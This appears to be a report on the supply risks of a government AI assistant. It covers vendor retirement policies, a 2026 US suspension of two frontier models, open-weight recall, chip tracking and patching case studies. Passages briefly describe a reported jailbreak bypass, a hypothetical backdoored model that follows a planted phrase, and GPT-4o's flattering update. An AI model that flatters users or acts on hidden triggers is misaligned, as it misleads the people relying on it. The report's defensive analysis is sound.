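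A customer can stay pinned to a model version only as long as the vendor offers it. In 2025 Anthropic's published policy was to give at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. That year Microsoft let customers choose whether a deployment of an OpenAI model on its platform would upgrade when a new default version appeared, upgrade when its current version retired, or not upgrade automatically. Under the last setting, the deployment stopped working on the retirement date unless the customer had already upgraded it.

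Sixty days is not long for a ministry that must test a replacement in several languages and perhaps get approval from a procurement office. New versions also arrive quickly. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, Fable 5.1 in September and Fable 5.2 in November. A ministry that needed eight weeks to test each one would have spent most of those months testing. It would probably do better to skip some versions and write a minimum support period into the contract, since a vendor can change the policy on its website at any time.

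Anthropic promised in November 2025 to keep the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. The promise doesn't require it to keep running them for customers, but it does make it possible, in principle, to reload a retired version for an investigation. A ministry could ask for the right to have this done.

Pinning a model doesn't pin the software around it. Between June and August 2026, Anthropic added a cyber classifier to Fable 5 and then replaced its biology classifier, without changing the model's name. An agency that had pinned Fable 5 would have had three successive sets of filters on the same model. The ministry should therefore run its test set on a schedule as well as at each new version, and ask the vendor to give the filters their own version number.

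### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday, 9 June 2026. That Friday at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, when it was 11:21 p.m. in Brussels and early Saturday morning in Singapore, the company received an export-control directive from the US government. A US official later confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the directive, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

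The directive required Anthropic to immediately suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off every customer, including Americans. Greenberg Traurig describes the directive as the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model.

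The government cited national security. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the administration feared hostile actors could jailbreak the models. Its concern came from the Amazon researchers' report on Fable.

Anthropic objected to the evidence and the procedure. The letter gave no details of the security concern, and officials had described only one narrow bypass, and only verbally. The bypass was essentially to ask the model to read some code and fix the flaws. Anthropic argued that if the government recalled every model with a weakness of this size, developers could release almost no new frontier models. It agreed that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a process set out in law, with clear rules and a technical basis.

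Most of the public detail comes from Anthropic, which had a strong interest in making the bypass look minor. Its later tests do support its case, since it found that every other model it tried could produce the exploit demonstration in the Amazon report, including its own small model Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If that is right, the suspension kept very little from attackers.

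The order may also have had a political motive. Fortune (2026) suggested that it had less to do with foreign users than with Anthropic itself. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had named Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let its models be used for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Politico reported that the administration had asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily and that the company had resisted. A foreign ministry cannot establish which motive mattered more. Either way, its service depended on a relationship between an American company and the American government in which the ministry had no part.

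Access returned in stages. On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of American companies and agencies (over 100, according to Bove), and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Fable returned to Anthropic's own services on 1 July, but Anthropic promised only to restore it on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds "as quickly as possible". A ministry that had bought Fable through Microsoft Foundry therefore had to wait for the government, then for Anthropic, and then for the work on Microsoft's platform.

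Foreign users of Mythos waited longer. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that Anthropic had offered the European Union access in early June after weeks of negotiation, and that the EU lost it within days. When the controls ended, Anthropic was still discussing international partners with the US government.

As part of the settlement, Anthropic also agreed to give government officials early access to any model that significantly advances capabilities relevant to national security, along with its safeguards, and to tell them quickly about serious jailbreaks of such models. This may make another sudden order less likely. But the seller's government will know about weaknesses in the ministry's assistant before the ministry does, unless the ministry's contract requires the vendor to tell it too.

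If the hypothetical ministry had used Fable for everything, it would have lost the assistant for 12 working days, in which it would have made about 1.2 million requests. Storing its data in its own country would not have helped, because the directive was based on the nationality of the users, not the location of the machines. A notice clause in the contract would not have helped either, because Anthropic itself got no notice.

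But the directive covered only two models. Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available, and the older Opus 4.8 would probably have been good enough for summarising pensioners' letters. The ministry could have kept working that weekend if its gateway had been set to send requests to Opus 4.8 whenever Fable failed. Fable's own fallback to Opus 4.8 might not have helped, because it applies when a filter blocks a request, and a suspended service may just return an error.

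Switching to a substitute model takes preparation. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to check their data-handling restrictions, validation procedures and promises to customers before switching, and to record when access stopped and what they used instead. A ministry that does these checks before an emergency can switch in minutes, but if it waits until access is suspended, the checks may well take longer than the suspension.

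### Allied governments look for a second option

Two days after the order, the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, said, "It is never a good idea to have one option," as quoted in Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). According to The Decoder, Thomas Regnier, the European Commission's spokesperson for technological sovereignty, told Euronews that emergency measures must not discriminate against partners and called the security problem a shared one.

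Politicians outside government were blunter. Bruno Retailleau, a former French interior minister who is running for president, warned that a country dependent on others for technology "can be unplugged overnight". Al Carns, until recently Britain's armed forces minister, complained that British hospitals had been piloting the model when a foreign government switched it off. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quoted both men. Tom Tugendhat, a former British security minister, told Euronews (2026) that the cut-off was not a mistake and was bound to happen as technology became part of warfare.

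Leaders of the G7, a group of seven large democracies, discussed a "trusted partner" scheme for access to the most advanced models, according to an Al Jazeera report carried by the Grenada Chronicle. Such a scheme might protect its members from the next order. Chatham House points out that it would also make other countries more afraid of being left behind, and a buyer outside the G7 would have reason to be afraid.

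France pointed to the Fable case when it announced that it would replace the American data company Palantir with a domestic supplier, Tom's Hardware reported, citing Reuters. Some other moves away from American technology that summer had begun before the case. The Commission had proposed its technological sovereignty package earlier in June, and Germany, France and the Netherlands had already been moving public bodies off Microsoft products, according to Fortune.

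Carney's advice is sound, but the choice of second option matters. A second American vendor would protect the ministry if the US government quarrelled with one company, but it might not help if the government restricted a whole class of models. In late June, OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners, reportedly at the US government's request. A model from another country, or one the ministry has already downloaded, gives better protection against such restrictions.

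### Downloaded weights

If the ministry had been running an open-weight model in June, an order like the one to Anthropic could not have stopped the model. The developer could have taken the file off its website, and the developer's government could have banned new downloads. But neither could have deleted the copy on the ministry's server, which the ministry could start without the developer's permission.

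The developer may still be able to sue a user who breaks the licence terms, since some open-weight licences forbid certain uses. But a court case takes months, and the assistant would keep answering letters in the meantime.

The same permanence is a problem when a version turns out to be dangerous. Suppose researchers discover that a popular open-weight model follows the instructions in any letter containing a particular odd phrase, because somebody planted that behaviour in its training data. The developer can publish a warning and a corrected version, but it usually has no list of everyone who downloaded the old one, and it can't change their copies. But when Anthropic added its new classifier to Fable, the change applied to every user from the day the model returned. The vendor can both cut off a customer and withdraw a dangerous model because it controls the only running copy.

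Developers of open models can therefore limit what a model can do only before they publish it. Moonshot had to remove the cyberattack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training before it released the weights. If the model's remaining hacking skill proves too great, Moonshot can make its next model weaker, but anyone who wants to keep using K3.1 Pro can do so indefinitely.

The ministry can still withdraw its own copies if it knows where they are. Keeping track of them across 40 agencies is hard, because a model file is easy to copy and a programmer may have put one on a test machine two years ago. Each inference server could send the fingerprint of its loaded model to the gateway every night. The ministry could then compare these fingerprints with a list of versions it no longer allows, though this wouldn't find a copy on a laptop.

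Open weights cannot be recalled once they are released. How much this should worry a buyer depends on whose risk it is considering. For a pensions agency, a sudden loss of service is probably a bigger danger than a flawed version that its own staff can replace. The people most at risk from a dangerous open model may be strangers whom someone else uses it to attack, and the buyer's choice of supplier does little to protect them. A ministry has more reason to worry about its own copy if its assistant can send letters and change records, because a planted phrase could trigger those actions.

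Open weights also give no protection at the other layers. The domestic data-centre company in the assembled system runs the model on chips that are probably American, and it may have obligations to the chipmaker.

### Locating a chip and disabling it

A location check establishes roughly where a chip is. In a ping-based check, a trusted server at a known location sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes two milliseconds, the chip is at most about 200 kilometres away. Using several servers in different cities can narrow the area.

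Network delays make the result less precise. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best. The method could show that a chip had left the country but not that it had moved from the ministry's building to a company across town. It also can't show who is using the chip, which matters if somebody rents it over a network. Well-resourced opponents might also be able to fake a permitted location.

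Nvidia, which makes most of the chips in question, has its own tool, Fleet Intelligence, which was optional for customers when the company described it in December 2025. It collects data on the chips' use, settings and faults and sends them to a portal that Nvidia hosts. Nvidia says the tool can only read data and can't change how a chip works. The company planned to publish the code for the part that customers install, which would let buyers check that claim.

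On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States (companies that buy AI chips and rent them out) to use the Fleet Intelligence tool, which already covers more than 100,000 chips. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that Nvidia will also keep inspecting customers' sites after delivery. Nvidia has not given a start date or said what will happen to neoclouds that refuse.

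The invented ministry's data-centre company could well be a neocloud. If so, Nvidia may learn about the ministry as well as about the chips. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that Nvidia now wants a neocloud's customer list, with each customer's capacity needs, before it allocates any chips. Nvidia can also take chips back if the data centre they were meant for falls behind schedule.

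The ministry's position could also depend on the data centre's other customers. Under the US rule on remote access, a foreign data centre that was already over the limit for Chinese customers has until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. A ministry that shares such a building should ask whether the operator has applied, and what happens to everyone else's service if it has not.

None of this switches a chip off. Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* says its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", and the company told Reuters that no feature lets Nvidia or anyone else disable a chip remotely, as quoted in TweakTown's *NVIDIA's new GPU location verification feature for AI GPUs to stop smuggling*. Nvidia's main argument is that hackers would target a hidden off switch, and that one stolen key could stop hospital scanners and traffic systems along with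 AI. It gives the example of the Clipper Chip, an American encryption chip from 1993 with built-in government access, in which researchers found serious flaws.

The argument is good, and Nvidia also has a commercial reason to avoid kill switches, because foreign customers would stop buying. But Nvidia is describing its own product, and a ministry can't practically inspect billions of transistors to check. It can monitor the routes a command would have to take to reach the chips. If the chips are in a disconnected room, no command can arrive over a network, so the remaining route is firmware and driver updates that somebody carries in.

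US law may soon require location checks on exported chips. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would make the Commerce Department require a security mechanism for advanced chips sent abroad. A House committee approved it 42 to 0, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025). The committee's version, as quoted by Rehman (2026) in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, gives the department up to a year after the act becomes law to impose the requirement and lets it choose among several mechanisms. An earlier draft, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), listed pings, on-site audits and certificates from an American company that keeps control of the chips, and it allowed other mechanisms. The mechanisms it named find or count chips but do not disable them.

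The chip industry's trade association called the requirements "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and physicist who supports the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia representatives had privately assured him the company could meet the requirements. Nvidia didn't comment, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

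On 3 December 2026, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach the Chip Security Act and two other bills on chip exports to the annual defence bill. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that this was the last approval the sponsors needed. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the Act will probably become law, but it had not as of 5 December.

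A buyer who signs a contract now should assume that location checks could apply by the end of 2027. The committee's text covers exports as well as chips that change hands inside a foreign country. If the ministry later passed its chips to a contractor in the same city, the requirement could apply to them even if it had not before.

### Disconnected does not mean independent

An order like the one in June could not cut off a disconnected on-site package, at least for a while. The vendor can't log in, so if its government told it to end foreign access, it could only write to the ministry and ask it to stop using the assistant. The ministry could refuse, and the assistant would keep working.

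The vendor could then stop cooperating, or its government could forbid it to cooperate, and the effects would build up slowly:

| What the ministry no longer gets | First effect | When |
|---|---|---|
| Security fixes and new models | None that clerks would notice, but known flaws stay open | From the first missed fix |
| Support staff | Repairs take longer or fail | At the first serious fault |
| Licence renewal | The software may lose functions or refuse to start | On the licence's end date |
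| Spare chips and parts | The assistant slows down | When the spares run out |

The licence could be the quickest of these to stop the assistant. Many business products contain a licence file with an end date, and a product that never connects to the vendor needs a new file every year or so. After disconnecting, the ministry may have 11 months to find another supplier or less than a week, depending on when its current file expires. Some software, however, only shows a warning or blocks upgrades at expiry.

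Spare parts last longer. If the ministry owned 32 chips and 5 percent failed each year (an illustrative rate), it would lose one or two a year, and four spares would last about two and a half years. But a network switch or cooling pump may be the weak point, because its failure can stop all 32 chips at once. The ministry can probably buy a pump locally, but a switch made for one vendor's servers may be available only from that vendor.

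A country can stockpile supplies more easily than people who can maintain the system. A local partner that maintains the package may depend on the vendor for training, tools and most of its income. Its engineers would then be under pressure to follow the vendor's instructions, even if they lived nearby and their contract was with the ministry.

American lawmakers know that servicing gives them power over machines they have already let a country buy. The MATCH Act, one of the two bills that accompany the Chip Security Act, covers chipmaking equipment. Under the current compromise, Faisal reports, companies such as the Dutch firm ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China. The US government would have a much more direct claim to control the servicing of an American AI package than of Dutch machines, although the bill isn't aimed at ministries with AI assistants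 and most buyers have much better relations with Washington than China does.

Disconnection therefore gives the ministry time, and how much depends on the contract. The ministry could ask for a permanent licence for the version it has installed, a stock of spare parts on its own premises, and repair manuals that its staff may use without the vendor. A vendor may refuse to grant a permanent licence or charge heavily for it, because it makes its money from renewals.

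Before it signs, the ministry can partly test whether the vendor could switch the system off. It asks the vendor for a test installation, disconnects it from every network, and sets the clocks on all the machines to the day after the licence ends. A clerk then asks the assistant to summarise a letter. If the assistant does not start, the ministry moves the clocks back to find the last day it works.

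## Patching: how a fix reaches every copy of the system

A vendor that can't reach a ministry's machines can't switch them off, but it can't repair them either. Somebody has to take each fix to the machines and install it, and what that involves depends on what has gone wrong.

An ordinary software flaw is a mistake in code, which may be in the inference server, a chip driver, the application, or a library (ready-made code that other programs use). A programmer corrects the code, and a machine that runs the corrected version no longer has the flaw.

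A flaw in model behaviour is harder to repair. If the assistant counts appeal deadlines from the date on the pensioner's letter instead of the date of the decision, there may be no faulty line of code to correct. The ministry can add a sentence to the standing instructions, which takes minutes. Someone can build a filter that holds back drafts containing a deadline until a clerk has checked the date, which may take days or weeks. The developer can retrain the model, which can take months and produces a new version that behaves differently in other ways too. Any of these will probably make the error rarer, but only testing can show by how much.

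### From discovery to confirmation

A patch, meaning a correction to software already in use, goes through seven steps. For a flaw in the inference server, these parties would usually perform them:

| Step | Hosted package | On-site package | Assembled system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Vendor or outside researchers | Vendor or outside researchers | Outside researchers or the software's maintainers |
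| Notice | Vendor, often after the repair | Vendor, in a bulletin to customers | Maintainers, in a public notice that the contractor has to look out for |
| Fix | Vendor | Vendor | Maintainers |
| Test | Vendor | Vendor, then ministry staff | Maintainers, then contractor |
| Distribution | Vendor, to its own servers | Vendor, by download or on a disk | Maintainers, by public download |
| Installation | Vendor | Ministry staff or local partner | Contractor |
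| Confirmation | Vendor | Ministry staff | Contractor, with a check by the ministry |

The vendor patches a hosted package, so the ministry may only need to ask whether the work is finished. In an assembled system, the contractor has to notice that a fix exists, and nobody will alert the contractor if it misses one.

Behavioural flaws are usually found by different people. Researchers worldwide look for security flaws in popular inference servers, but hardly anyone outside the ministry checks how an assistant counts days under the country's pension law, so the ministry's clerks will probably find an error there first. On a hosted service, they then have to persuade the vendor that the error is worth fixing. Once the vendor agrees, the fix can reach everyone at once, as the new cyber classifier for Fable 5 did.

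### The SharePoint attacks of July 2025

SharePoint is Microsoft's program for storing and sharing office documents. Organisations can run it on their own servers or use SharePoint Online, which Microsoft runs for them. In July 2025 attackers began breaking into SharePoint servers through flaws in the software. Microsoft's *Customer guidance for SharePoint vulnerability CVE-2025-53770* (2025) states that the flaws affected only the servers that customers ran themselves. SMU, an American university, used the online service, so it told readers in its notice *Microsoft SharePoint Vulnerability* (2025) that it was not affected.

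Customers who ran SharePoint on their own servers remained exposed even if they had installed Microsoft's regular July update on the day it came out. The update fixed two related flaws that researchers had demonstrated in May, but attackers then got around the fixes. Computing's *Microsoft issues emergency patches for SharePoint zero-day vulnerabilities* reports that the new attacks had been under way since at least 18 July and had compromised at least 85 servers.

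Microsoft published its warning on 19 July. It released the fix for SharePoint 2016 on 21 July, the deadline for US civilian agencies to apply the fixes, according to NDTV's *Microsoft issues urgent security patch for SharePoint after active attacks*.

The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2025) passed on Microsoft's advice that the 2016 and 2019 versions needed two updates, one for the server and one for its language pack. Administrators also had to replace the server's machine keys, which it uses to recognise its own data as genuine, and restart the web software on every server. Otherwise, an attacker who had copied the old keys could have used them to get back in after the patch.

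Microsoft's guidance doesn't explain why the flaw didn't affect its own service. The company may have patched that service earlier or run different code on it, so the case is weak evidence of how fast vendors patch. It is much better evidence of how much work a flaw can create for customers who run their own copies.

An AI buyer can inherit the work of patching. Phillips lists SharePoint Server, the self-run version, among the products in Microsoft's disconnected on-site package, with support until at least 2035. The 2025 attackers would have had trouble reaching a disconnected copy over the internet, but a dishonest employee inside the building would have been able to reach it more easily.

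### Flaws in the inference server

vLLM is a free inference server that the contractor for an assembled system could easily choose. It has more than 3 million downloads a month, according to OX Security's *Millions of AI Servers at Risk*. On 2 February 2026 researchers disclosed a flaw in it with a severity score of 9.8 out of 10.

*CVE-2026-22778*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, describes the two stages of the attack. The attacker first sends a broken image, and the server returns an error message that contains an address in its memory. Computers normally place programs at random positions in memory so that attackers can't find them, but the leaked address cuts the number of guesses needed from 4 billion to about eight. The attacker then exploits a second flaw, in a decoder for the JPEG2000 image format, and may be able to run code on the server. At the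 ministry, that code could read pensioners' letters as the server processed them. Orca Security knew of no confirmed attacks when it wrote about the flaw.

Integrated packages were affected too. In *CVE-2026-22778*, Red Hat, an American software company, lists three of its own AI products as affected because they contain vLLM. Buyers of those products had a company to supply the fix, while users of the free version of vLLM had to find it themselves.

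The fixes also came in quick succession. Version 0.14.0 of vLLM had fixed a different flaw, described in CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-22807*, which let code hidden in a model's folder run while the server loaded the model. But 0.14.0 still had the flaw that researchers disclosed in February, so operators who had just updated had to update again, to 0.14.1. In June, NVD's *CVE-2026-41523* (2026) recorded another way to run code on the server, which version 0.22.0 fixed. A contractor that had stayed on 0.14.1 for stability then had to accept several months of other changes to get the fix.

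### How many self-run servers are out of date?

Outsiders can count unpatched self-run servers if their owners have left them open to the internet, but they can't count a hosted vendor's unpatched machines. The public evidence therefore covers only self-run servers.

Most of the counts concern Ollama, a free program for running open-weight models on anything from a laptop to a server. They differ enormously:

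- Cisco Talos found 1,139 exposed Ollama servers in September 2025 with Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected machines. insecurestack, in *EU's exposed AI infrastructure*, ran the same search in April 2026 and found over 25,000, about 7,600 of them in the European Union. Shodan had become better at recognising Ollama in the meantime, which probably explains part of the increase.
- Censys' *Ollama Drama* left out machines that offered more than 45 services at once, because many of them looked like decoys set up to attract attackers. About 10,600 exposed services remained.
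- SentinelOne's *Silent Brothers*, a joint project with Censys, mapped Ollama servers across the internet. SC Media's *Internet-exposed Ollama AI servers widespread* gives the total as 175,000, and 48 percent of them could call tools.
- The security company Cyera estimated in May 2026 that roughly 300,000 were exposed.

The highest figure is the newest, but the methods differ too much for these numbers to show a trend. The age of the software is a better indicator for a buyer. Malware Patrol's *Over 14000 Ollama instances exposed to the internet* found that only about 7 percent of the 4,400 exposed servers it checked ran the latest stable release. People who leave a server open to the internet are probably also careless about updates, so a ministry with a competent contractor should do better, though a forgotten test machine at one of its 40 agencies might not.

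Cyera published its estimate when it announced "Bleeding Llama", a flaw in Ollama. An attacker sends the server a malformed model file, and the server reads past the end of it into memory that may contain passwords or other users' conversations. NewMaxx (2026), in *Ollama Bleeding Llama and Windows Auto-Update RCE*, reports that the fix came out on 25 February and the public announcement on 5 May. For the 69 days in between, the fix protected only those who updated routinely, without waiting for a warning. Thailand's national cybersecurity centre issued its notice, ThaiCERT's *Critical Vulnerability in Ollama May Expose Over 300,000 Publicly Accessible Instances* (2026), two days after the announcement.

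NewMaxx advised Windows users to turn off automatic updates for the time being because Ollama's updater for Windows had unpatched flaws of its own.

### One repair, many operators: PHP in October 2026

PHP is a programming language that runs about 70 percent of websites. On 21 October 2026 its maintainers released emergency fixes for two flaws, together called PHP2Shell, that could let a stranger run code on a web server. The ministry's assistant may not use PHP, but this is one of the clearest recent examples of what happens when many separate operators have to install the same fix.

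Just finding the flaws took years. *A structural failure* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the PHP Foundation, the non-profit body behind the language, found one of them in 2024 but stalled for months over a fix. According to *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over* (Whittaker, 2026), the bugs known in 2024 had seemed impossible to exploit. In 2026 the security firm Calif, with some help from AI, built working attacks.

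The foundation then spent months secretly getting patches to the largest web hosts. Everyone else learned on 20 October that a fix would come the next day. A ministry whose website was at a large host may have been safe before it had heard of PHP2Shell, while a ministry running its own server had no head start on the attackers. Large operators get this advantage whether or not their engineers are better.

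Chainguard, a company in the distribution chain that supplies ready-made software components, shipped the fixes before the agreed date. Its chief executive said that reports of attacks justified this. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, finds the reports unconvincing and the decision wrong. Shipping early protects a supplier's own customers, but attackers can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw in everyone else's copies.

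Attackers moved quickly once the flaws were public. The internet company Cloudflare counted only thousands of attempts in the 10 hours before the announcement, but the count reached tens of thousands 45 minutes after it and hundreds of thousands within two hours, according to Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*. Meanwhile, operators spent the day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the fixed version and how to tell that it had installed, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026).

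Reclaim Hosting, which hosts websites for universities, manages the software for some customers while others run their own, so its records allow an unusually direct comparison. *Reclaiming the PHP2Shell* (Jadin, 2026) reports that Reclaim patched all its shared and managed hosting within a day of the release. Customers who ran their own PHP could get the fixed version from 22 October, and Reclaim asked them to install it by 27 October. On 5 November some still hadn't, and Reclaim was replacing their old versions itself.

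The official fixes covered only PHP 8.2 and later, so Reclaim had to move some sites to a newer version, and their owners had to check that the sites still worked. Reclaim moved about 34 schools to a new platform in bulk.

Very few attacks succeeded. Germany's cybersecurity agency found the flaws harder to exploit than it had expected, and a week later the security analyst Adrian Sanabria knew of successful attacks on decoys but of no real break-in. Irei (2026) asks in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the alarm was an overreaction. Whittaker gives some credit to the secret early patching and some to luck, which seems right. Operators who were slow to patch escaped mostly because the attack was difficult, and the next flaw may be easier to exploit.

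*Fixes issued for critical PHP vulnerabilities* (Kelly, 2026) reported that security agencies told operators to patch at once or take their systems offline. Some European government agencies did take websites down, according to Censys' *PHP2Shell*. A ministry that can't patch quickly may have to choose between leaving a service exposed and closing it.

### Counting the days of exposure

The ministry can measure its exposure in agency-days. One agency that uses a flawed system for one day counts as one agency-day. In this invented example, each of the 40 agencies either depends on one central system or runs its own copy:

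| What happens after a flaw becomes public | Calculation | Agency-days |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor fixes one central system after 3 days | 40 × 3 | 120 |
| Half the agencies patch their own copies in 7 days and half in 45 | 20 × 7 + 20 × 45 | 1,040 |
| The same, but the slow half takes 14 days | 20 × 7 + 20 × 14 | 420 |
| A contractor patches one shared, assembled system after 7 days | 40 × 7 | 280 |

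The separate copies produce almost nine times as much exposure as the central fix, and the slow agencies account for 900 of the 1,040 agency-days. Cutting the fast agencies' patching time from seven days to one would reduce the total by only 120 agency-days, while cutting the slow agencies' time from 45 days to 14 would reduce it by 620. A ministry with one spare engineer should therefore send that person to the agencies that haven't started patching.

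The last row matters for the choice between a package and an assembled system because most of the difference comes from the number of separately run copies. An assembled system doesn't need 40 copies. If all the agencies share one inference server, the contractor has only one installation to patch.

The sum counts every day of exposure equally, although attacks can increase a thousandfold within hours of an announcement. It also leaves out how much harm an attack could do at each agency. A day of exposure is presumably worse at the pensions agency than at the agency that maintains the parks.

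### When the update is the fault

Central updates also spread mistakes quickly. On 19 July 2024 the American security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update, a small file of instructions for detecting attacks, to its protective software on Windows computers. The software expected 21 pieces of information but received 20, and when it tried to read the missing one, it crashed the whole computer. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but by then about 8.5 million machines had crashed, according to Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled flights and hospitals postponed appointments. Many computers would not start until somebody deleted the file by hand.

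Some of those customers had chosen to stay one version behind as a precaution. Their setting applied to the main program but not the detection files, so they got the bad file anyway. A ministry that pins its model but not its filters is similarly exposed to a faulty filter update.

An AI example is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users and agreed with them far too readily. OpenAI later said that its standard tests and a small user trial had looked good. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it. The rollout finished on 25 April. Three days later, OpenAI began restoring the old version, which took about a day.

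An update like that might make the ministry's assistant start telling pensioners that a hopeless appeal was promising. The error would trigger no alarm, because every letter would be fluent and polite. But OpenAI could undo its mistake centrally for everyone, while CrowdStrike's customers had to go to each machine to fix it.

If a faulty central update reaches the ministry, it hits all 40 agencies at once. A staged update, which goes to a few agencies first, might hit only 4. But staging delays good updates too. Suppose the ministry waits two days before it updates the other 36 agencies. Each good update then reaches them two days late, which adds 72 agency-days of exposure. If a bad update takes two days to notice and undo, staging cuts the disruption by 72 agency-days, from 80 to 8.

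The days of exposure that staging adds and the days of disruption it prevents are equal here, so the decision depends on how often updates are faulty and how bad a day of exposure is compared with a day of disruption. If the ministry considers one day of disruption as bad as 50 days of exposure, staging is worthwhile when more than about one update in 50 is faulty. If attackers are already using the flaw, a day of exposure may be just as bad as a day of disruption, and staging would be worthwhile only if more than half of all updates were faulty. The ministry should therefore stage routine updates and install emergency fixes everywhere at once, after a quick test.

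The first four agencies should also differ from one another. If all of them work in the majority language, a fault that affects only a minority language will go unnoticed and reach every agency.

### Carrying a patch into a disconnected site

A disconnected site needs several extra steps between distribution and installation:

1. A named employee outside the site checks the vendor's bulletins and public warnings every working day.
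2. That employee downloads the patch on a separate machine, along with any earlier patches it depends on.
3. A second employee checks the vendor's digital signature, which shows that the file came from the vendor and that nobody has altered it since.
4. Staff scan the file for malicious code, copy it to a clean disk and carry it into the building.
5. They check the signature again on a machine inside, because somebody could have swapped the disk on the way.
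6. They install the patch on a test copy of the system, then on the live one.
7. They carry a record of the new version numbers back out, so that the vendor knows what it is supporting.

If a courier goes in once a week, a patch waits three or four days on average before any testing starts. The ministry should therefore agree in advance who can order an extra trip. Missing parts cause more trouble than file size, which is seldom a problem because a model of several hundred gigabytes fits on a portable drive. An installer that has to download a library from the internet will stop, so the vendor should supply one complete bundle and test it on a machine with no connection.

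Disconnection makes some flaws less urgent. The February attack on vLLM needs both a malicious image and the memory address in the server's error message. An outside attacker could attach the image to an appeal, and the pensions agency would scan or copy it onto the system, but the attacker would never see the error message. In such a case, the ministry can probably wait for the next scheduled trip, provided somebody has worked through the attack and knows why waiting is safe.

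### An inventory of components

A component inventory, often called a software bill of materials, lists every piece of software in a system, including the libraries inside other programs. With an inventory, a one-minute search can answer the question that took PHP operators much of a day. Sanabria points out that PHP also runs inside routers, storage devices and other equipment, where few owners would think to look.

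The list has to include the software inside each product and the libraries that software uses. In the vLLM case, the decoder with the second flaw was in a library that vLLM used. A contractor who had listed only "vLLM" could have missed a warning about the decoder, and a buyer of Red Hat's package might not have known that it contained vLLM.

An AI system also has parts that an ordinary inventory leaves out. Some invented entries for the ministry's assembled system might be:

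| Component | Version | Settings that matter | Who supplies the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference server | vLLM 0.22.0 | Code from model folders blocked | vLLM's maintainers |
| Video and image decoder | Version number and file fingerprint | JPEG2000 turned off | The decoder's maintainers, through vLLM's |
| Main model | File fingerprint | Maximum answer length | Model developer |
| Guard model | File fingerprint | Threshold for each language | Guard model's maker; contractor for thresholds |
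| Standing instructions | Version 31 | None | Ministry |
| Chip driver | Version number | None | Chip maker |

The settings column is there because the same version can be safe at one site and dangerous at another. The vLLM flaw recorded in June could be exploited only if the operator ran the server in a mode that skips certain internal checks to save time.

A vendor that hosts the service will rarely hand over its full inventory, but the ministry can ask whether a particular publicly known flaw affected the service and when the vendor fixed it.

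### Testing a patch before accepting it

Before accepting a patch, the ministry should check that the flaw is gone. A version number is only partial evidence. Censys' *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker* follows PHP repairs across the internet by reading the version each server reports, but Reclaim put an adapted patch on some older versions, and a server patched this way may still report its old number. Sometimes the new version is installed but the flawed code is still running, because an administrator forgot to restart the program. If the maintainers publish a harmless test for the flaw, the contractor should run it before and after the update.

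The security settings also need testing. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-4944* describes a flaw in which vLLM ignored the operator's instruction to block code from model folders, but only when loading models from two particular families. The configuration file would still have looked correct. To catch this, the contractor can load a model folder containing harmless code that writes a line to a file, then check whether the line appears.

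The ministry then tests how the new version behaves. It already has a set of test letters for its filters and can add questions with known answers, such as appeal deadlines. It runs the set through the old and new versions in every language its agencies use. With 1,000 letters in each of three languages, ten seconds per answer and ten letters at a time, a run takes 50 minutes, which is short enough even for an emergency.

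The ministry learns most from the letters on which the two versions differ. Suppose that in one minority language the old version gets 20 of the 1,000 wrong and the new version gets 30 wrong. The difference between those totals could be due to chance. But if the new version corrected 5 of the old mistakes and made 15 new ones, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven only about 4 percent of the time. A clerk can read all 15 new mistakes in half an hour, and if most of them involve the same kind of letter, the patch has probably damaged something.

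Because answers vary at random, the ministry should also run the old version twice and count how many answers change. If 20 letters get different answers in that test too, the 20 differences between the old and new versions may be mostly chance.

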